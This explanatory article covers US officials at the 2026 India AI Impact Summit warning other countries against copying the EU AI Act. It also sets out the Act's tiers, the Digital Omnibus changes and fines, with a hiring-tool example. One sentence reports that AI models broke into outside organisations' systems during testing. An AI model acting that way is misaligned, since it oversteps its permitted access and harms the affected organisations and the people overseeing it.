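# The US call at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit not to copy the EU AI Act

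## What US officials said in New Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in New Delhi in February 2026. Sriram Krishnan, then the senior AI policy adviser at the White House, was among the US officials who attended. According to Politico, he cited the European Union's AI Act there as an example of what to avoid. The 2024 law sets duties according to how risky an AI use or model is.

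Many governments are still deciding how to regulate AI, and the EU and the United States offer them different models. The EU wrote one law for the whole technology. US officials prefer sector-specific regulation, in which existing regulators in fields such as medicine and employment update their rules to cover AI. India also relies on its sector regulators. But people inside and outside its government worry about depending too heavily on foreign technology, and the US delegation had come to promote American technology.

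### The remark and the panel of 18 February

Politico's report is the source for the remark about the AI Act. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a watchdog group critical of Krishnan, also says he criticised the EU over the Act at the summit. But the group published it six months later and may have drawn on Politico's article, so it does not count as independent confirmation.

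Other outlets covered Krishnan's appearance on a panel on Wednesday 18 February. The Indian magazine Business Today (2026) gave the fullest account. A report by the Indian news agency ANI, published in Lokmat Times as *India can leverage US innovation to build AI tools for citizens* (2026), placed him at a "special session on the sidelines" of the summit. Neither account mentions the EU. Krishnan may have made the remark elsewhere that week, or he may have made it on the panel and the Indian reporters left it out because they were more interested in what he wanted from India.

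Krishnan outlined the AI Action Plan, the strategy that the Trump administration released in July 2025, and described it as three pillars. The first is infrastructure. The administration wants to make it easier to build the power supply and data centres that AI needs. The second is innovation. Krishnan said he wanted to spare Gemini, OpenAI, Grok, Anthropic and startups not yet founded some of the "regulatory red tape" of earlier years. The third is to get the world to use the American AI stack, which means US chips, data centres, models and applications, offered to other countries as a package. He thought this pillar mattered most to India.

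The "red tape" line is the closest these reports come to what Politico reported, but the match is weak. Krishnan presented the first two pillars as mainly domestic, and he was referring to American red tape. *US urges India to build on 'American AI stack'* (Patel, 2026), written for the regulatory news service MLex, offers better support. It reported that the White House was urging allies such as India both to use US infrastructure and to pursue light-touch regulation. So the American message that week included advice about other countries' rules, whatever Krishnan's exact words about Europe were.

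He spent most of his time on the panel on the third pillar. He said the largest US cloud companies would invest at least $600 billion in the following year, and that allies should build on the result. Indian companies, he said, would add local languages and culture, and would run the models on infrastructure in India so that responses were fast. He wanted the American stack to be "the bedrock that everyone builds on", but said this did not mean giving up strategic autonomy.

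Some of his Indian listeners doubted that last part. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, replied on X that India had to fight to keep its next generation of technical talent. Deepak Shenoy, who runs the investment firm Capitalmind, agreed and wrote that India needed technology that nobody could deny it "if America doesn't like us". According to NewsX (2026), Pawan Khera of the opposition Congress party accused Krishnan of openly casting India as a "puppet state" in AI and the Modi government of keeping quiet about it. All three objected to dependence but didn't discuss regulation.

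Krishnan was more accommodating two days later, when he moderated a US panel on AI exports. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Partnering on American AI Exports Powering the Future* (2026), he praises a new model that the Indian company Sarvam trained with Nvidia's help, and says a country or company can choose which layer of the AI stack to build on. Two Commerce Department officials on the panel said that groups of US companies would make joint offers, and that buyers had asked for these to be as simple as small, medium and large T-shirt sizes.

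In September 2025, Krishnan had already told a Washington conference that winning the AI race comes down to market share, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). The warning against European-style rules therefore came from an official whose job included finding foreign customers for American AI companies, some of which would have to comply with such rules. That is a reason to check the advice against evidence, but it doesn't show that the advice was wrong.

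### Who Krishnan was

Krishnan, a native of Chennai, worked in the technology industry before joining the government. He began at Microsoft, working on its cloud service Azure, and later held product jobs at companies including Facebook and Twitter. In 2021 he became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, and in 2023 he opened its London office. He left the firm in November 2024, and the following month Donald Trump announced that Krishnan would advise the White House on AI. David Sacks, the administration's "AI and crypto czar", had recruited him.

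Accounts differ on how much US policy Krishnan wrote. The Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Sriram Krishnan*, calls him "a key architect" of the AI Action Plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted when the plan came out that its named authors were three other people: Sacks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The interview series Statecraft credits a fourth, Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, as the "organizing author". According to New Kerala (2026), The Washington Post wrote that Krishnan helped design the plan. This more modest description fits the other accounts best.

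He also helped draft an executive order against state AI laws and the National AI Policy Framework, a set of proposals for Congress. In May 2026 he helped broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI give the US government access to new models before release and 30 days to assess their capabilities and security risks. The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* reported both the agreement and his departure. The agreement suggests he was willing to arrange some government oversight with the companies' consent, and so did not oppose oversight as such.

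Krishnan announced on 6 June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to a Reuters story published in the South China Morning Post as *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). He said he would keep advising the White House from outside. He has since been raising a venture fund of about $500 million to invest in AI companies, according to The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*. Sacks had already moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory body. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a colleague who was carrying on their policy line inside the White House and had worked with both men to get federal law to override state AI laws.

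A second Krishnan appears throughout the coverage of the summit. S. Krishnan is the secretary, or top civil servant, of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which played a leading role in organising the event. Both men spoke at the US session on 20 February but made different points. S. Krishnan warned against becoming tied to "just one dependence" and asked for trusted partners. A summit quotation attributed only to "Krishnan" could come from either man, so readers may need to check which one spoke.

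NewsX wrongly described Sriram Krishnan as an adviser to a "US House Select Committee" on AI policy. He worked for the president, not Congress. NewsX also wrongly said he spoke on a Saturday; ANI's report of the session is dated Wednesday.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The New Delhi meeting was the fourth in a series. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It was a closed event about AI's risks. South Korea held the second, also about safety, in Seoul in 2024. France called the third, in Paris in February 2025, an AI "action" summit, and India called its own an "impact" summit. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in 2027.

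American policy changed along with the summits' names. In Paris, Vice President J.D. Vance spoke dismissively of safety concerns, and the United States did not sign the closing statement. Krishnan was also in that delegation. The Revolving Door Project points out that it included nobody from the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body set up after the Bletchley Park meeting.

Observers disagree about how much the change of theme from "safety" to "impact" means. The Indian outlet BOOM, in a commentary titled *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, treated the change as a policy position in itself. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, welcomed the new vocabulary but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by participants from the Washington think tank Brookings, takes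 a middle view. It describes a real turn towards spreading AI around the world, at an event it considers closer to a trade show than a policy conference. It also notes that safety was still on the programme. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, and several panels dealt with testing.

Krishnan does not seem to have been alone in criticizing the EU at the summit. A participant from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote in *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) that regulation had become a faux pas in the name of innovation, and that the EU had become "a magnet for criticism" for trying to regulate AI. This is one person's impression of a very large event, and that person was critical of the trend.

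Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, while *Taking stock* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that co-organised a panel at the summit, puts it at 600,000. Neither explains its figure, so attendance can only safely be put in the hundreds of thousands. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The leaders of India, Brazil, France, Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka attended, as did the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. The United States sent no head of government, and Kratsios led its delegation. The summit opened on 16 February and closed on the 20th or 21st, depending on the source.

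### The New Delhi Declaration

The summit ended with a joint statement, the New Delhi Declaration. The full text is on an Indian embassy's website as Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). It has seven themes, which the Indian hosts called chakras:

- access to AI resources such as computing power
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- AI in science
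- access for social empowerment
- skills and training
- energy efficiency

Under most of these headings, the endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" a project that came out of the summit. One is a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources. Another is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt.

The Declaration is not binding, sets no deadlines, and gives no body the task of checking what the endorsers do. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in its few pages, and "regulation" does not appear. In the passage on security, which comes closest to the subject of the AI Act, the endorsers recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" while promoting the public interest. European and American officials could each read the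 last phrase as a description of their own approach.

Published counts of the endorsers range from 88 to 92, mostly because more governments joined after the summit. On 21 February the Indian government announced 88. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said these were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. By 23 February the figure was 89 in MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). The embassy's list also has 89 names, including Bangladesh. On 24 February the government announced that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined since the 21st, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*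 (2026). An Indian government magazine still gave 91 in the second half of March.

The best figure is therefore 91 endorsers (89 countries and two organisations) as of 24 February 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's figure of 92 may come from counting the United States twice, since Brookings wrote that the US "joined 91 countries and international organizations" in signing. The 81 in The Pioneer's headline looks like a mistake, because the article itself gives 88.

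The United States endorsed the Declaration, even though Kratsios said at the same summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings reads the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding international rules and new international bodies. That seems right, but the concession was small, because the Declaration creates no global governance and its preamble includes a promise to respect national sovereignty. The EU and China also endorsed it, so an endorsement doesn't show whether a government prefers the EU's approach to regulating AI or the one Washington recommends.

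## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act bans the riskiest uses of AI, sets detailed duties for others, requires notices or labels for some, and leaves most alone. It sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and include the models behind chatbots.

The law entered into force on 1 August 2024 but takes effect in stages, and only part of it applies so far. In July 2026 the EU postponed the most demanding stage, the duties for high-risk systems, through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The table shows the position in December 2026. For a large company, the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures.

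| Part of the Act | Applies from | Maximum fine (flat sum or share of worldwide annual turnover) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (fines possible from 2 August 2026) | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
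| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the whole Act with the July changes marked, shows that the Act covers any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if someone in the EU uses their system's output there. American AI companies therefore have to comply if they want European customers.

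Most of the duties fall on "providers", the companies that develop an AI system and release it under their own name. Organisations that use the system in their work are "deployers" and have fewer duties. The Act exempts AI made only for military, defence or national security purposes, AI made only for scientific research, and people using AI in their private lives. It also does not cover research and testing done before a product is released, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

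### Banned practices

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview by the EU's executive, counts nine banned practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in harmful ways
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways
- social scoring
- predicting whether a person will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
- recognising emotions in workplaces and schools
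- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

These short labels make some of the bans sound broader than they are. The crime prediction ban, for example, covers only predictions that rest entirely on profiling or personality traits. Police may, under strict conditions, use real-time identification in a few situations, such as searching for a missing person or responding to a terrorist threat. Emotion recognition at work is legal for medical or safety reasons.

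### High-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. The Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. It names particular uses within each area. In employment, these include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

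An AI system can also be high-risk if it serves a safety function in a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, or is itself such a product. In both cases, it is high-risk only if that law requires an outside safety assessment of the product. Cars and aircraft instead follow their own sectors' laws, which will add similar requirements over time.

A system in one of the listed areas is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, such as a tool that only sorts incoming documents by type. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and has to document why. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The Commission had proposed that providers using this exemption no longer have to register their systems in an EU database, but Freshfields notes that this proposal was dropped in negotiations, so they still have to register,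 with less paperwork. The boundaries of the high-risk category were still unsettled in July 2026, when the Commission's guidelines on them were in draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, which the Act calls a conformity assessment. In most of the listed areas the provider does the assessment itself, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. So most companies in this tier will not need anyone's permission to sell their product, but they must keep evidence that it complies.

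### Transparency duties and uses left alone

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must label it. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect. Those that had such a system on the market before August got until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

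More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on labelling AI content by the time these duties began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duties can apply in addition to those for high-risk systems, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants could be subject to both.

Most AI systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games, fall into none of these categories. The Act requires almost nothing of the companies responsible for them. These companies must take steps to help their staff understand AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

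Other EU laws still apply to these systems. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, over sexualised images linked to its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A country that copied only the AI Act would therefore get less protection than Europeans have.

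### Duties for general-purpose AI models

The duties for general-purpose models apply whatever customers use the models for. The Commission uses a working test to decide which models count: training took more than 10²³ computing operations, and the model can generate language, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025). The maker of such a model must:

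- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Makers of free and open-source models can skip the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the threshold for counting as general-purpose. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁵. The higher threshold is meant to cover frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time.

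Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing, so a new model below the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it. The Act therefore lets a company argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new law.

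Makers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The risks that concern the Commission include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

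The Act does not require companies to get the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. Others can comply in their own way. Companies whose models were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply, EUbusiness reported.

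### Who enforces the Act

The Commission's AI Office enforces the duties for general-purpose models. It also supervises many AI systems that run on their provider's own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office is normally responsible, while a national authority usually supervises an app that a small company builds on OpenAI's model. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI that EU institutions use.

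Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from model makers, test their models and require them to reduce risks. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers when those are not enough.

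The Commission used them for the first time within weeks, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 26 August, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that the companies were in the US, Europe and Asia.

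The confusion probably comes from the Commission's public confirmation of the requests on 1 September, which the news agency AFP reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had written about them on LinkedIn the weekend before. She said the Commission was "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies comply. She had also told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission was using its new powers for the first time and that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

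The Commission did not name the companies. The requests came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. A request is a preliminary step and does not mean that the Commission has opened a formal investigation or suspects the recipient of breaking the law.

On 11 September the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier went further, saying that AI companies needed to get their models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall them. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also called the Act "fully enforced", but the high-risk duties were still more than a year away, and makers of older models still had time to comply.

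It is also unclear how much enforcement the AI Office can manage. Before its new powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. The Digital Omnibus contains a promise of "adequate resources" for the office but no figure.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

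The Digital Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its official text is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

The biggest change is the delay for high-risk systems. Duties for those in the listed areas had been due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products moved back by a year, to 2 August 2028. The lawmakers explained that the technical standards companies needed were late, and so were the national bodies that would oversee compliance. They acknowledged that this had led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". This admission concerns how the EU prepared for the law, and the lawmakers did not conclude that high-risk systems should go unregulated.

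Some systems may escape these duties for much longer. A provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption rewards companies that release a product early and leave it largely unchanged. It may matter less for AI than for other products because developers update AI systems so often, but that depends largely on which updates count as significant.

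The Omnibus also makes compliance easier for smaller firms. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, and regulators must take their size into account. Some of this help now extends to "small mid-caps". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* defines these as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

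Other changes deal with overlapping rules. AI in machinery will fall mainly under the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add AI requirements to that law by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can remove duties that existing safety law already covers to the same standard. These changes move part of the Act closer to sector-specific regulation, the approach US officials recommend, but the EU still wants each sector to provide the same level of protection.

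The Omnibus made the law stricter in one area. Since 2 December 2026, the law has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps made for this purpose, as well as other systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider has no reasonable safeguards in place. A provider of an ordinary image generator does not break the law just because its model is technically able to produce such material. Users break the law only if they use a system for that purpose.

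Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead work on the amendment, said that it extended deadlines while preserving the Act's architecture, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The National Law Review warned companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. The text mostly supports both descriptions, since the risk tiers survived, the model duties went ahead on schedule and the AI Office gained powers. But the amendment did pause the high-risk duties, which affect far more kinds of business than the model duties do.

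### Example: a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company with 60 employees and a turnover of €10 million sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The company did not make the underlying AI model, and no larger company owns a stake in it.

A few duties already apply. The company must help its staff understand AI. If the tool chats with applicants, it must tell them they are talking to AI. A version that judged applicants' emotions from video interviews could fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work.

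The main duties start on 2 December 2027. If the company first releases the tool after that date, it must take these steps:

1. **Classify the tool.** It evaluates job candidates, so it is high-risk. The exemption for low-risk tools is not available, because ranking people on their personal characteristics is profiling.
2. **Manage the risks.** The company must identify how the tool could cause harm, such as by marking down women or older applicants, reduce those risks, and keep doing so for as long as the tool is in use.
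3. **Check the data.** The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must look for bias. It may use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, if it cannot find and correct bias any other way and follows strict safeguards.
4. **Design for oversight.** The tool must keep logs and be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Someone at the employer must be able to understand its rankings and overrule them.
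5. **Write the documentation.** This includes a technical file, for which the company can use the simplified form, and instructions for employers.
6. **Set up a quality management system.** These are written procedures for staying compliant. A firm this small can follow a simplified version of some parts.
7. **Assess, declare and register.** The company checks the tool against the requirements itself, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that shows a product meets EU rules, and enters the tool in the EU database.
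8. **Monitor the tool after sale.** The company must fix problems and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants could count.

Employers that use the tool must follow its instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used. A rejected applicant may be able to ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

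If the company had put the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, neither it nor the employers would have these high-risk duties unless the design later changed significantly. Only a tool intended for public authorities would have a final deadline for compliance regardless of design changes.

The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, and for large ones the higher. This company's limit is therefore 3% of €10 million, or €300,000. A firm with a turnover of €2 billion could face 3% of €2 billion, or €60 million. The same method gives the limits for other breaches:

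| Breach | Limits in the Act | Small firm, €10 million turnover | Large firm, €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | 7% × €10 million = €700,000 | 7% × €2 billion = €140 million |
| High-risk or transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | 3% × €10 million = €300,000 | 3% × €2 billion = €60 million |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | 1% × €10 million = €100,000 | 1% × €2 billion = €20 million |

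Without the rule for small firms, the job tool company could face a fine of €15 million, one and a half times its annual turnover. The Omnibus extended the rule to small mid-caps, but not for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could now be fined at most €3 million for breaking the high-risk rules, down from €15 million, but it could still be fined up to €35 million for a banned practice. The rule does not cover the separate fines for makers of general-purpose models.

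These fines are upper limits, and authorities have to consider how serious the breach was. For a small company, the cost of complying may matter more than the risk of a fine, though that cost is disputed.

### Which parts a country could copy

The risk tiers are the easiest part of the Act for another country to adopt. Its legislature could ban a few uses of AI, name some sensitive ones and leave the rest alone. Existing regulators could enforce the rules, so the country could combine risk tiers with sector-specific regulation. Deciding which uses belong on each list is harder, and another country's lists might be very different from the EU's.

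**The model duties** could also be adopted on their own. They apply to a small number of companies, and not to the job tool company in the example. A government could require safety tests and incident reports from the makers of frontier models without placing duties on ordinary businesses that use AI. But it would need specialists who could judge the results and a market that the companies did not want to lose. They might stay away from a small country.

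The product-safety system is much harder to reproduce. It consists of technical standards, conformity assessments, bodies qualified to carry them out, and authorities that check products on sale. The EU already had one for products such as toys and lifts, but still could not get the AI standards ready in time. A country starting without such a system would probably need longer.

**Copying the whole Act** would mean adopting all of this, along with the Act's many references to other EU laws on data protection, product safety and fundamental rights. A country would have to replace those with references to its own laws, existing or new. It would also have to choose between the original timetable and the one the EU adopted after falling behind.

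Advice not to copy the Act could be right for one of these parts and wrong for another. For example, if the paperwork for hiring tools proved too expensive, that would be a reason to avoid the high-risk duties, but not to let the makers of frontier models leave serious incidents unreported.

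## The American case against the EU model

Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, made the fullest American argument at the summit. He spoke on Friday 20 February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (SpaceDaily, 2026). He did not mention the EU or its AI Act. But he had told NBC News in January that rules like the AI Act were "an absolute disaster", and in his speech he gave reasons why a government might agree.

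### Large companies and developing countries

Kratsios said that focusing AI policy on "safety and speculative risks" instead of concrete opportunities "entrenches incumbents" and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. He did not explain how, but the usual explanation starts with fixed costs. A company needs lawyers, documentation and a quality system whether it has ten customers or ten million. Suppose these cost €200,000 a year. That is 2% of turnover for the job tool company in the earlier example, which has a turnover of €10 million, and 0.01% for a firm with a turnover of €2 billion. The large firm would probably spend more, but not 200 times more. Some small firms would drop the product or sell themselves to a larger rival, leaving fewer competitors in the market.

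The same reasoning applies between countries. A startup in a poorer country has less capital and fewer specialist lawyers. If its government copied the AI Act, the startup would have to comply at home before it had earned anything abroad. Foreign suppliers might also withhold products from a small market with demanding rules.

Kratsios compared AI with nuclear power, which he said the world had for decades abandoned as a foundation for abundance. His point was that excessive caution also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. For example, when a diagnostic tool is delayed, nobody can identify the patients it would have helped.

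This argument does not fit the AI Act very well. The Act addresses its most speculative concerns, such as loss of human control over AI, through the duties for models with systemic risk, which apply to a few of the richest companies in the world. Small firms are more likely to face the high-risk duties, many of which deal with familiar problems such as discrimination in hiring. The fixed-cost argument therefore works well against the high-risk duties but has little to do with speculative risk. The EU's simplified forms and lower fines for small firms reduce the problem but do not remove it.

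Kratsios also said developing countries are falling behind because they lack money for chips, data centres and power, and lack people with the skills to put AI to use. A country could follow his advice on regulation and still have both problems.

### Local and sector-specific rules

Kratsios next claimed that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". The AI Act lends this some support, because the EU wrote it to fit European product safety law and European ideas about fundamental rights, and its list of sensitive uses came out of European negotiations.

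The argument for governing AI locally counts against global bodies and careless copying, but it does not show that local rules should be light. A government that studied the options and chose EU-style risk tiers would also be governing locally. Kratsios wanted light rules, and warned his audience against trading the capacity to innovate for "the self-satisfaction of technocrats".

His third claim was that sector-specific regulation, with "smart updates" to existing frameworks, best allows businesses to adopt AI because they can expect future rules to develop from current ones. A medical regulator already has staff who understand medical devices, and manufacturers already know its procedures. A separate AI law gives manufacturers a second set of definitions to learn, and possibly a second regulator. EU lawmakers accepted part of this criticism when they used the Digital Omnibus to move AI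 in machinery mainly under the machinery law.

The approach depends on regulators writing the updates. If they don't, companies may not know how an old rule applies to a new product, and the courts will have to decide. General-purpose models are also hard to regulate this way, because the same model may give medical advice and screen tenants, and no single sector regulator is responsible for the model itself.

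Despite the rhetoric, the US and EU positions overlap on regulating AI by use. Kratsios endorsed regulation by "use-case" as well as by sector, and the AI Act sorts most high-risk systems by use. The two sides disagree more about whether the same requirements should apply across all those uses, and whether companies should have to meet them before selling their systems.

Kratsios supported some regulation. He named lack of trust as one of the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States, and said that frameworks to safeguard the public interest, some regulatory and some not, "are necessary to earn the public's trust in AI". He said the administration wanted to help legislators write a national framework that would protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers, families and communities.

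He had made a similar argument to a House subcommittee in January. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he saw a robust role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, in setting standards for trustworthy AI. Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane* reported that he also urged Congress to adopt a single national rule book. So by "local" he seems to have meant national, at least for the United States.

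### From Paris to New Delhi

Vice President Vance had made the argument about incumbents a year earlier, at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Vance, 2025, *Remarks*, transcript). He also wanted people to be sceptical of established companies that call for safety rules, according to PYMNTS's news report *Vance*.

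He cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as his evidence. He said small firms had to choose between endless legal costs and the risk of massive fines, and that some had simply blocked European users. The GDPR has applied since 2018, so its effects can be studied, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties have not started. But the GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, while the AI Act does not regulate most uses of AI. The AI Act's costs could be lower overall, even if they are heavy for the firms it affects.

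Vance invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". He then said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on US technology companies. These statements are hard to reconcile, because any country that copied the AI Act would impose new obligations on American companies that sell there, and its government could reasonably have heard the second statement as a warning.

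The AI Action Plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), followed in July 2025. In it, the administration called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and told agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder it. The administration also complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and it wanted US diplomats to argue for approaches that promote innovation. Krishnan and Kratsios were therefore giving advice in New Delhi that was already settled policy.

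Parts of the Plan also support the case for regulation. It attributes slow adoption partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it calls for the government to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks.

To guard against biological weapons, the US administration proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use DNA synthesis suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It wanted this requirement enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. The rule would be a binding precaution against a catastrophe that may never happen, so the administration doesn't reject precaution in principle. Its quarrel with the EU is partly about which risks are serious enough to justify precaution.

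The American position on international rules hardened. Vance said in Paris that the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it, though he may only have meant that individual countries should have friendlier laws. A year later, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether.

### The job applicant tool under US law

The company with 60 employees and a tool that ranks job applicants would have much less to do before launch in the United States. There is no general federal equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk duties, so it could sell the tool without a conformity assessment, an entry in a public database or a CE mark. Employment law would matter mainly once an employer started using the tool. Three federal laws are the most relevant:

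- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and covers employers with at least 15 employees.
- The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over, and covers private employers with at least 20 employees.
- The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bans discrimination against disabled people and requires reasonable adjustments for applicants. It also covers employers with at least 15 employees.

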